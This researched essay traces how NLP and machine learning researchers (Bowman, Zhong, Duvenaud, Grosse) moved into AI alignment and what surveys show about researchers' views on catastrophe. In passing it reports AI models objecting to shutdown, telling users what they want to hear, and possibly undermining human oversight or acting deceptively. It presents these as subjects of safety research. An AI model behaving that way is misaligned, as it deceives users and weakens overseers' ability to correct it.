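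The reason was competition. If a company without a lead stops, its rivals carry on, and the most capable systems then come from developers who may take fewer precautions. Bowman had used similar reasoning. In 2022 he rejected a halt to AI research partly because it would need the whole world to cooperate, and in 2024 he warned that a clearly unnecessary pause would be very costly and damage the company's credibility.

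But the change removes part of the basis for his case. He had proposed a check for policies of this kind, the "LeCun Test". A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely or at least fail in a way that everyone could see. Under the 2026 wording, a sceptic could nearly always point to a competitor close behind and carry on. Published risk reports may help with the second part of the test, since they could make a failure visible.

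The change also affects the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, which works only if a developer that finds a problem is willing to discard an expensive training run and start again. *Putting up Bumpers* says that if alignment proves slow and costly, the "competitive and regulatory landscape" must give developers as much time as they need for it to succeed. Researchers at a company that will stop only if it is well ahead may not get that time.

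## What other NLP researchers believed

Shortly before Bowman left for Anthropic in the summer of 2022, he and ten colleagues asked other NLP researchers for their views on the field's main disputes, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the results that August. The team called the project the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents also had to guess their colleagues' answers. The survey shows how unusual Bowman's worries were in his field about six months before ChatGPT came out.

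### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The team aimed to survey active researchers, which it defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. It counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, or about 5% of those who qualified. The published results cover only these 327.

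Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. The team offered no neutral option and told people to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. Respondents could also call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. These answers made up less than a fifth of the total on every question, and the percentages exclude them.

Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The team deliberately did not define the term, since any definition would have put some people off, and told respondents to use it as they thought the community should. The statement on progress was that "recent developments in large-scale ML modeling", for instance in language modelling, are "significant steps toward the development of AGI". The statement on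 catastrophe was that the decisions of AI or machine learning systems could plausibly lead, before the century is out, to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The table shortens these and five other statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
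| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

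Respondents guessed their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe almost exactly, but their guess about scaling was off by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. Some of the accuracy may be luck. Respondents chose one of five ranges, each 20 points wide, and anyone with no idea is likely to choose the middle one. The average guess will then be close to the truth when opinion is evenly split, as it was on AGI. The guess about catastrophe is less likely to be luck because it was well below the middle.

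These results suggest that Bowman was less isolated than one might expect. More than a third of respondents thought an AI catastrophe was plausible, and a small majority thought their field should make AGI a priority. Among those who thought AGI important, 74% saw recent models as steps towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Bowman's case required only that larger models would keep gaining valuable abilities, not that scaling would solve every problem. Even so, colleagues who thought the field was too preoccupied with scale had less reason to plan for what scaling might produce.

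### What a 5% response can support

The 36% figure could be off by more than the usual sampling error of about five points either way, because the 327 respondents were not a random sample. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, emailed 568 of the most prolific authors, and promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Some 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

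The larger uncertainty is about who chose to answer. If a share *p* of all 6,323 researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, and they were *k* times as likely to respond as the others, the survey would find a share of *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If *k* is 2, a result of 36% means that the true share was only 22%. If *k* is one half, it was 53%. The same assumptions put the share who saw progress towards AGI anywhere from 40% to 73%, so the survey can't establish what the majority thought on a question that divided respondents so closely. They put the share who believed in scaling at 29% or less. The survey is therefore good evidence that a sizeable minority took catastrophe seriously and that few researchers thought scaling would be enough.

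The survey may overstate belief in progress towards AGI. In the US, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, and people who agreed were also more likely to see progress towards AGI. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Michael and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their personal networks probably affected who answered. Those networks included people interested in alignment. Bowman was on the team, and Julian Michael, the paper's lead author, later ran a safety and alignment laboratory at Scale AI before moving to similar work at Meta, according to Data Skeptic's *The NLP Community Metasurvey*. The team decided against reweighting the results by country because it had so few respondents from Asia, who might not have been typical.

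The word "plausible" can also mean anything from possible to likely. About 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP's future effect on the world would be good, so many of them probably did not think a catastrophe was likely. Respondents also imagined different catastrophes. Some called the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by a system with only a minor role in a warning network could start one if two countries were already close to war. Bowman's central worry was systems that seek power, but such a mistake would not require one. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war.

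Even on the lower estimate of 22%, about 1,400 active NLP researchers thought an AI catastrophe was plausible. Bowman estimated that a couple of hundred people, from all fields, were working on alignment at the time. Far more people shared some version of the worry than changed their research because of it, so the worry alone can't explain why a few of them moved.

### Later surveys of AI researchers

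The most recent large survey of AI researchers is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled them since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

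AI Impacts asked respondents for a probability instead of agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the outcome, in the previous survey's wording, as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

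The difference between that 51% and the metasurvey's 36% doesn't show that worry had grown, because the two surveys sampled different groups. None of the six venues belongs to the ACL, though some researchers publish both there and at ACL venues. The questions also differed. The metasurvey used nuclear war as its comparison, and a nuclear war could kill a great many people without ending humanity or its control over its future. It also asked about decisions made by AI systems in this century, while the AI Impacts wording covers any future advance in AI, with no deadline. Finally, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might or might not call it plausible.

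The change between AI Impacts' own surveys is a better guide, although the doubled median probably exaggerates it. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next, and the mean rose by only about two points. Researchers did bring forward the date by which they gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in late 2024. But their timelines depended a great deal on the wording of the question, and when AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098.

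These questions don't show whether researchers had rejected the arguments for alignment or had never heard them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people about this, most of them academics working on machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, and 58% knew as little about scalable oversight. This fits Bowman's impression from conferences that most of his colleagues did not know the argument. Field also found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such concepts, and recommends explaining them better. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about alignment, so explaining it to everyone else might change few minds. The sample was also small, with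 a response rate of about 10%, and it included fellows of an AI safety programme.

### Ruiqi Zhong's narrower case for alignment

Ruiqi Zhong started in NLP in 2018 and moved to scalable oversight in 2021, after only three years in the field. In his essay *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, from about May 2023, he tried to persuade colleagues without asking them to believe in AGI or in systems with goals. He had noticed that some of them took "alignment" to mean preventing an AI takeover, and others, training a model to get high ratings from people.

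He found the usual definition of alignment too broad. If a program that sorts product reviews marks "I like the product" as negative, it has failed to do what its designer intended, and by that standard nearly all AI research is alignment. So he excluded any work that makes a system more capable, and gave higher accuracy on GLUE as one example. Bowman, by contrast, counted teaching a model what the labels in such a task mean as alignment, so the two could disagree about whether the same piece of work qualified.

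Zhong thought that two problems remained after the subtraction. One is specification, or working out what a system should aim for. A lawyer who works on AI regulation in the US and a journalist who covers celebrities in France should get different news recommendations from the same language model. The developers know neither of them, so they train and test the model on their own preferences. Many models could pass those tests equally well but differ in what they recommend to the lawyer and the journalist, and the developers would not know which one to choose even if the models were more capable.

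Specification is also hard because people disagree. NLP researchers who build filters for toxic text already see this when annotators from different backgrounds label the same sentence differently. They usually take a majority vote or an average and treat it as the right answer. Zhong saw this disagreement as a political problem that system designers shouldn't settle alone, and he suggested studying how a model might find statements that people with different views could all accept.

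The other problem Zhong raises is oversight, or judging a system's output reliably. Checking a summary of a 3,000-word article requires reading the article, and checking a legal document requires hiring a lawyer. His hardest example is a web app that runs a fast algorithm based on a paper about fairness in machine learning. Checking it would require an expert in web development, fair machine learning and parallel programming. Even experts make mistakes, and a confident, professional tone can lead them to overlook errors, so a model trained to get high ratings may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

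Summarisation and annotation are common NLP topics, and researchers in the field have long struggled with the cost and unreliability of human evaluation. Zhong's proposals include splitting a book into parts that people can check, and testing whether non-experts working with a model can do better than either alone. Bowman's sandwiching experiment tested the second idea. Zhong also saw a large overlap with human–computer interaction. When annotators make mistakes, researchers in that field might improve the instructions, while alignment researchers worry more that a model will learn to exploit the mistakes.

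Zhong wanted to build systems that could do things he couldn't, in a way he could check, and he gave this usefulness as a reason to work on alignment. The same usefulness makes his subtraction hard to apply, because such work, like RLHF, tends to produce more capable models.

Zhong's reasons for moving are unusually varied. He thought that universities suited the work because they don't have to make a profit and because large companies could always get the top benchmark score by spending more. Many colleagues would have agreed with at least part of this, since more than four in five metasurvey respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the next decade. He also mentioned AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 write and run its own code, as a sign of growing risk, but it appeared in 2023, two years after he moved, so it can't have prompted the move.

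He left his most controversial reason until the end of his essay. He thought it highly probable that within ten years companies could automate 90% of the cognitive tasks of the most capable human experts, without any fundamental new ideas from universities. He agreed that this sounded insane. Because he believed it, he preferred to work on aligning capable systems instead of making them more capable. The order makes sense for sceptical colleagues, but anyone who stopped reading early would have missed a belief that he said helped decide what he worked on.

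### Objections from within NLP

Some metasurvey respondents objected to the very question about catastrophe. They said that nobody should discuss AI systems as if they made decisions, because every "decision" goes back to people who chose the training data, the design, the tests and the uses. If they are right, research centred on dangerous machines has the wrong focus.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a fuller version of this case in a public statement in March 2023, responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the people and companies deploying AI already do harm with it, pointing to exploited workers, the taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, warnings about powerful future minds distract from these harms.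 They wanted regulators to make companies disclose what they build and hold them accountable for the results.

Bowman had already given part of a reply in his 2022 essay, where he argued that more capable systems would make existing harms such as surveillance worse. Another reply is that human decisions can lead to a disaster nobody chose. A government that connects an unreliable system to its missile warnings is responsible for what follows, but holding it to account afterwards would not undo a war. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can predict their systems' behavior well enough for responsibility to work as a safeguard. If they can, the priority is to hold developers accountable, and if they can't, someone also has to find out how to control the systems.

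The metasurvey offers some evidence against treating the two concerns as rivals. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall to think a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest this may reflect the harm that technology already does to these groups. People who thought AGI important also tended to worry about misuse and the carbon footprint of large models, though the pattern was weak. An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews found a similar mixture of concerns. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, but 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

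But people who hold both worries still have to choose which one to work on. Bender and her colleagues objected to where attention goes, and a survey of opinions can't show whether work on catastrophe takes money, students or regulators' time away from present harms.

Zhong's essay avoids much of this dispute. He left goal-seeking systems out of his definition because researchers had not agreed on how to define or measure goal-seeking, so a colleague who rejects all talk of machine agency could still work on specification or oversight. This omission also means that his definition gives nobody a reason to put catastrophe at the centre of NLP, though he did not ask for that. He thought it was good that researchers were basing their work on different guesses about how fast AI would progress, since nobody knew.

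## David Duvenaud: from probabilistic models to society after AGI

Bowman and Zhong explained their moves after making them. David Duvenaud, who teaches computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto, also gave a long interview sixteen months before his move. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he said that he had spent hundreds of hours on AI safety research and couldn't name a concrete contribution. By the end of 2024 he had led a safety team at Anthropic and returned to Toronto to study what happens to people if alignment succeeds.

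### Neural ordinary differential equations

Duvenaud worked on probabilistic deep learning, which builds neural networks that estimate how likely each possible answer is. A book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes had drawn him to probability by making it sound as if one simple theory could handle all reasoning under uncertainty. He told Gates that he found deep learning intellectually unsatisfying but reluctantly took it up because it worked so well.

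Duvenaud is best known for neural ordinary differential equations. His CV lists a best paper award for this work in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. In one common design, each layer makes a small change to the numbers it receives, so that *h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + *f*ₖ(*h*ₖ), where *h*ₖ stands for the numbers after *k* layers and *f*ₖ for a learned change. The designer has to choose the number of layers in advance.

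Duvenaud and three colleagues replaced these separate changes with a continuous one. Their network learns a rate of change, d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*, *t*), and a numerical solver, like those engineers use to predict a satellite's path, computes the final numbers. The solver takes smaller steps where the numbers change quickly.

Continuous models suit data that arrive at irregular times. A patient may have blood tests on Monday and Tuesday and then none for three weeks. A network that expects evenly spaced readings needs somebody to fill in the missing ones, while a continuous model can run for the three weeks without them. Duvenaud expected his research to lead to better simulations of systems like the weather. The research had little to do with whether an AI system does what its users want, and he said he wouldn't have chosen it if he had been trying his hardest to build AGI either.

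### The decision of 2017

In an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on research into AI risk, Duvenaud dated his turn towards safety to around 2017. He and Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who later studied how training data shape a model's answers, decided that they were "finally going to actually try to contribute to AI safety". Both took on doctoral students. The interview came out in March 2025, but Filan recorded it the week Duvenaud's sabbatical ended, probably in October 2024, so Duvenaud was recalling a decision made about seven years earlier.

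His CV supports the date, since it lists a 2017 NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI that he helped to organise. The word "finally" also fits, because he had given talks in 2014 and 2015 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. He and Grosse had been writing papers together since 2013, so they already knew each other's work well when they made this decision.

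His own publications changed much less and gave little sign of his 2017 decision. His CV lists 31 refereed papers from 2018 to 2022, and none has "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Most are about differential equations, generative models and better ways to train networks. A few would count as AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, such as a 2019 paper on undesirable associations in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model). Titles are a rough guide, and his students may have published safety work without him.

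### What he said in February 2022

Vael Gates, who belonged to the AI safety community in Berkeley, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 about the future of AI and the arguments that it could be dangerous. Gates picked most of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Nearly all the published transcripts are anonymous, but Duvenaud, interviewed on 2 February, let Gates use his name. His interview is better evidence than most public accounts because he had no new job to justify and no group to recruit for, although he knew he was talking to someone who took the risks seriously.

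Duvenaud first estimated that he had spent about 1,000 hours on safety research, then lowered this to 400 or 500. That is about two hours a week if he did all of it after the 2017 decision. He was a little ashamed of his record. He and his collaborators would identify a problem, describe it and demonstrate it in a toy example, and by then it seemed too obvious to be worth a paper. One such problem concerned programs that learn what people want by watching what they do. These programs have to allow for mistakes, because a driver who crashes while distracted did not want to crash. He gave up on such papers halfway, and he said that "pretty much every time" someone else wrote the same paper and it turned out to be useful to the field.

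He also said he stayed in his own area because it was a "really fun niche" with satisfying problems within his reach. He could work on an idea with a few people, get a small version running and let others develop it, which he called almost a matter of lifestyle. He was explaining why he didn't work on building AGI, but the same pleasures would have kept him from working full-time on safety. He thought status was probably his strongest motive, and he liked being a minor public figure without a boss. He described himself as a hanger-on in the AI safety world, largely because he admired the people in it, whom he considered unusually honest with themselves about what they wanted.

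Duvenaud thought that expensive AI systems would most likely do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well within five or ten years, and that everything would change quickly about five or ten years after that. He added that it could easily take one or two decades longer. The NLP metasurvey, later the same year, suggested that far more researchers worried about catastrophe than did anything about it. Duvenaud was a clear example, since he accepted the argument, liked the people and had tenure, but mostly worked on something else for five years.

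He also did not think alignment research was going well. He called the practical experiments at Anthropic and elsewhere "doomed", because nobody can be sure that people describe their own wishes correctly. If an owner tells an assistant to stop doing something meant for the owner's benefit, an assistant that always obeys can never do more than the obvious, but one that sometimes overrules its owner, as a parent would, may be wrong about what is good for them. He saw no way around this. But he also thought the experiments were about the best anyone could do, and he saw none of the wasted careers he had seen in other fields. He therefore already thought well of Anthropic more than a year before he worked there.

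### Sixteen months at Anthropic

Duvenaud joined Anthropic in June 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since he spoke to Gates, and that spring he had given interviews to the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC about the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Any of this may have influenced him, but he did not tell Filan what had changed. He said he had been a mainstream academic interested in AGI, and that the safety community had hoped he would join it and lend it legitimacy. He told Filan that he "finally actually was able to take the plunge in a serious way".

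That phrase fits the 2022 interview better than the 2017 decision. Someone who heard only his summary for Filan, in which the decision led gradually to the sabbatical, could easily conclude that he had spent those years working on safety. The earlier interview shows that he had an intention, some students and some unfinished papers. He did not clearly redirect his research toward safety until he moved to a new employer.

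At Anthropic he led a team of five that built evaluations of whether AI models could undermine human oversight. He told Filan that the team found much about its evaluations unsatisfying but had a deadline, so it published them and stated their problems. In Toronto he had dropped papers he found unsatisfying. The deadline and a team working on the same problem may have increased his output more than any new argument did. He also co-authored several papers on how models can go wrong, including one with Bowman on their tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

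Duvenaud brought general strengths to alignment, such as experience running research projects and a reputation in mainstream machine learning. Very little of his sabbatical work resembled his earlier work on neural differential equations, and unlike Bowman and Zhong, he did not claim that his old field had prepared him especially well for alignment.

### The return to Toronto

Duvenaud extended his sabbatical at Anthropic to nearly a year and a half and left when it ended, whereas Bowman's turned into a job. He did not give Filan a specific reason for leaving, but he said he had tenure, freedom and some reputation, and wanted to use them on problems that nobody else had an incentive to work on.

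Alignment research at Anthropic was small and experimental when he arrived, but now, he said, many sensible and skilled people were doing it. He still thought the world as a whole badly neglected technical alignment, but hardly anyone was asking what should happen after it succeeded. He had been asking safety researchers that question for years. He later told 80,000 Hours that he used to ask people at the laboratories how an aligned AGI would end up running a country. He suspected that the government would demand a version that never refused its orders.

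Two appointments listed on his CV may also have attracted him to this kind of work. In 2024 he received the first Schwartz Reisman Chair, worth $500,000 Canadian, and became co-chair of the university's institute for technology and society. These gave him money and a suitable setting for the work, though he mentioned neither to Filan.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that his case was exactly what tenure was for. It let him pursue a "crazy direction" that most people disagreed with and in which he might have no particular expertise, and he said the university encouraged this. But colleagues who thought AGI might be close had mostly left for companies, among them Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI. Those who stayed in machine learning tended to dismiss the idea. That left few people in his department who accepted the premise of his work on life after AGI and could tell him where his reasoning went wrong.

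### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

In January 2025 Duvenaud, Jan Kulveit and four others published *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a version appeared that summer at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI systems already do what their operators want and argues that people could lose control of their future anyway, so strictly speaking its subject isn't alignment. Duvenaud explained the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 21 August 2025.

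The argument starts with work. Economists often reply to fears about automation that people will always find jobs at some wage, because even if machines are better at everything, it is worth leaving people the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but employing people also takes time, supervision and the correction of mistakes. If an hour of someone's work adds $3 and supervising it costs $5, the employer loses money even if the person works for free. He compares future workers to 12-year-olds, whom companies wouldn't want even at a dollar an hour. A hospital that let a person operate when a machine was safer would look irresponsible, even if its managers preferred human surgeons.

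Once people's work is worth little, it no longer pays to educate them, and governments lose a reason to treat them well. Duvenaud thinks that Western states have respected freedom and property for the past two or three hundred years mainly because doing so made them richer and stronger. In an example he takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Prussia began to educate ordinary people in the eighteenth century, despite resistance from its elites, because armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and untrained peasants. Duvenaud argues that if competition forced rulers to share power when they needed people, it could also push them to stop sharing it when they no longer do.

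Politics would also become more dangerous for governments. People without jobs might live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They could then get richer only by persuading the government to pay their own group more, and millions of them would have time to try. Duvenaud thinks a state would find this intolerable and restrict protest. Doing so would be less risky than it is today, because the state wouldn't need people to work and wouldn't have to fear a strike or a mutiny by human soldiers. He recalls the Canadian truckers who blocked the capital with their vehicles during the COVID-19 pandemic, which people couldn't do in his scenario because nobody would have a truck.

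Kulveit contributed most of the argument about culture. Customs and ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so a culture that badly harmed its people tended to die out. AI systems that mostly talk to one another could develop ideas that do people no good. These systems could also win human allies. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o, but brought it back because so many users had become attached to it. Duvenaud offered this as an early sign of people demanding resources for an AI system, though he agreed that these users had got what they wanted and weren't disempowered.

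This need not make people poor at first. Goods and services would become cheap, and life might be comfortable for a long time. The danger would come when land or energy ran short again. A family living on an acre would then be using resources that could run a vast number of digital minds, and others might consider that selfish. People would have no power left to defend their share.

The political step is the most important and the hardest to test. Duvenaud names two countries whose governments get part of their revenue from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. In Saudi Arabia, the ruling family hands out comfortable posts, which people can lose if they make trouble. Norway was already a strong democracy and distributed its oil wealth widely. That suggests a country's institutions at the time of the change matter as much as whether the state needs its people. This is only partly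 reassuring, because Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army.

### Would aligned AI systems protect people?

The obvious objection is that aligned AI systems could be very capable advisers, warning their owners that a law or habit will leave them powerless in twenty years and helping them resist it. Filan put a version of this to Duvenaud in 2024, and Wiblin later raised it too. Duvenaud called it the biggest reason for hope.

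He replies that people cannot always prevent a disaster they see coming. Everyone may see a world war approaching and still be unable to stop it, and companies become more bureaucratic even as their staff watch it happen. Good advice to each person does not solve a problem that requires all of them to act together. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal AI systems. A system that helped its owner organise an effective protest or a coup would threaten the state, so the public would probably get a restricted version.

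He told Filan that aligned AI systems looking after human interests would be in a similar position to sincere animal rights activists looking after the interests of monkeys. The activists win some parks and protections, but they don't grow more powerful over time as companies and states do, and they have to keep defending the parks against people who want to build houses there. The aligned systems would likewise be competing with systems that cared only about growth.

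The replies show that aligned AI might not be enough, but they don't show that people would lose. Better advice and better ways of making agreements could also help people coordinate, and Duvenaud said it was unclear which force would prove stronger. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make a prime minister take away citizens' rights, and Duvenaud answered that coordination between leaders might save the situation. At a workshop he helped organise in July 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their people's welfare, while another participant presented a model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend a great deal on welfare.

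Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He defines doom as the loss of almost everything he values, even if people are still alive in some form. That includes a future in which more competitive beings have replaced humanity, even if he found those beings fairly interesting. He said his estimate would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought such a future was good. Most of the estimate therefore depends on his values, so it isn't comparable with the answers to AI Impacts' question about human extinction or disempowerment. It also covers ordinary alignment failures. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual loss of influence, followed by a faster takeover or a failure of alignment.

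### The same worry in 2022

Duvenaud had already said much of this in the 2022 interview. He told Gates that he shared the usual fear of runaway machines but was "also just worried about our normal institutions". He wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk more about runaway governments, and thought the world could become a permanent dystopia like North Korea with or without AI. He said that civilisation currently needs people to run it, and that people who stop being useful will end up without power. He also made the monkey comparison, likening humanity to primates who had produced a slightly cleverer species and lost all say over their future.

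In 2022, though, he talked mostly about surveillance, censorship and misleading news, and about how AI would make it easier for governments to control everyone, which they had so far been too incompetent to do. By 2025 his main point was about incentives, which is a stronger argument because it applies to well-meaning governments too. He had also changed his mind about what to do. In 2022 he could think of no concrete action, and he feared that AI safety would decline if it grew too fast. In 2025 he said he hoped to do such an amateurish job that sociologists, historians and economists would feel provoked into doing it better.

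He may well have chosen the subject in 2024 because others neglected it, as he told Filan, but he had also been thinking about it for years, and he described himself to 80,000 Hours as "reflexively fearful of the government". He had told Gates that academics settle in a niche and then invent a principled story about why it will matter in the long run, and that he might still be doing this himself. Although the early interview doesn't rule out that he did this again, it shows that he didn't make up the worry to explain why he had left Anthropic.

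### Work up to 2026

Duvenaud now works mainly on keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests after AGI. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, calls this "civilizational alignment" on its page *David Duvenaud*. He has taken the subject to a wide audience through articles in *The Guardian* and *The Economist* and interviews such as the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025). He has also helped to organise three workshops on society after AGI, the latest in May 2026. His CV, last updated on 8 June 2026, lists a paper accepted by ICML 2026 on patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models, which brings the subject closer to something researchers can measure now.

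One project is closer to his old field. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, were training a language model only on text written up to 1930. They could ask such a model for newspaper headlines from 1940 and check how much probability it gave to the real ones. If the method worked on the past, they could use it with a current model to forecast the 2030s, and perhaps to show politicians where a policy would lead. The hardest part was keeping out later knowledge, such as a mention of genetic engineering in a text supposedly from the 1930s. Duvenaud, Radford and a third researcher introduced such a model, called talkie, in 2026. He had said his greatest fear was spending his time on "fun technical problems instead of the problems that matter", and he had described his research to Gates in much the same way.

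He has also advised organisations whose aims he shares. One was Workshop Labs, a start-up that planned to give people AI assistants trained on their own data, so that each person would control, and earn from, the system that automated their job. In August 2025 he thought the company could do good, as Anthropic could, but might speed up the process it was meant to soften, and he saw no clear way for the founders to bind themselves to doing only good. Thinking Machines, another AI company, has since bought Workshop Labs, and his role ended in March 2026.

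Since June 2025 Duvenaud has been a scientific adviser to LawZero, the non-profit through which Yoshua Bengio is trying to build AI without goals of its own. His CV still listed the position in June 2026. LawZero's profile, *David Duvenaud*, gives his background but doesn't describe his role. He advises several safety organisations while working as a professor, so the position is better evidence of which projects he supports than of how he spends his time.

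## Roger Grosse: from training theory to data attribution

Roger Grosse, Duvenaud's colleague at Toronto, made the 2017 decision with him but has published only a few paragraphs about his reasons. His technical papers are a better guide to his move. In 2015 he helped develop an approximation for training neural networks faster. In 2023 he used a refined version of it to find out which training texts had led a language model to object to being shut down.

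### Four short statements

Grosse had worked on deep learning since before neural networks dominated AI. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that has supported him since 2017, lists a paper he co-wrote in 2009. He earned his doctorate at MIT and became a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. He mainly studied what happens inside a network as it trains, and how to make training faster and the results more reliable.

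In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Grosse wrote that humanity had built dangerous technologies before, but none that "deliberately pursued long-term goals that may be at odds with our own". He thought people would probably build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades, and that the only hope of a good outcome was to prepare well in advance. He didn't mention a particular model, paper or conversation that had persuaded him. He probably wrote the undated statement around August 2021, before ChatGPT, since he was still an assistant professor and described an ongoing project that led to a paper that month.

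Grosse intended to focus on safety as much as he could "while maintaining the quality of the research". Duvenaud had found that hard, and had given up on several safety papers because they seemed too obvious. Grosse planned to choose problems that built on his group's expertise in deep learning, and he listed four.

One was to use prover-verifier games to get neural networks to give answers that are easy to check. In these games, one network, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that an answer is right, whether or not it is. The verifier does well only if it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Grosse wanted games that the networks could settle only by finding a proof system, a kind of message that supports right answers but can't support wrong ones. This is a form of scalable oversight, and his group carried it out in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier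 Games* (2021).

He also wanted better tools for understanding neural networks, which became his main work at Anthropic. The other two plans concerned scaling laws, which he valued for forecasting AI, and mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. Neither plan is named among the four questions on his University of Toronto homepage as of August 2026, but he may still have worked on them, since the page lists current interests rather than publications. The questions are how to trace a surprising behaviour to the training examples responsible, how to get reliable information from models that people don't fully trust, how to remove dangerous information from a trained model, and how to assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception. The last is close to the worry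 about mesa-optimizers.

Grosse writes on his homepage that alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now", because AI is progressing so fast. In his earlier statement, he wrote about preparing for something a few decades away. He seems to have become more worried about how much time is left, though he doesn't say when or why.

Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical, according to a news item about the University of Toronto's *What Now?* podcast. Unlike Duvenaud, he stayed after the sabbatical ended. Bowman describes himself as on leave, but Grosse's homepage lists his professorship and his Anthropic job side by side. On the podcast, he called working on AI systems while investigating their safety a "difficult needle to thread." He added that developers of more capable models have to meet new requirements, such as keeping the models secure from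 bad actors and making sure they won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. The university's short account includes no argument that the benefits of such work outweigh the risks.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, made him a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme in 2024. His project is about safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. He wants to find out which of a model's properties a stage of training has changed, and to estimate or limit the probability of rare behaviours. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting rare behaviours. Suppose a model carries out a harmful plan in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if the model is then used in ten million conversations a day, it will carry out about ten such plans daily.

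### K-FAC

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that connect one layer to the next, to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each weight, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. This is slow when the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, because the steepest direction points mostly at the opposite wall, so the steps zigzag across the valley and make little progress along it. A method that also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes in each direction, can take short steps across the valley and long ones along it.

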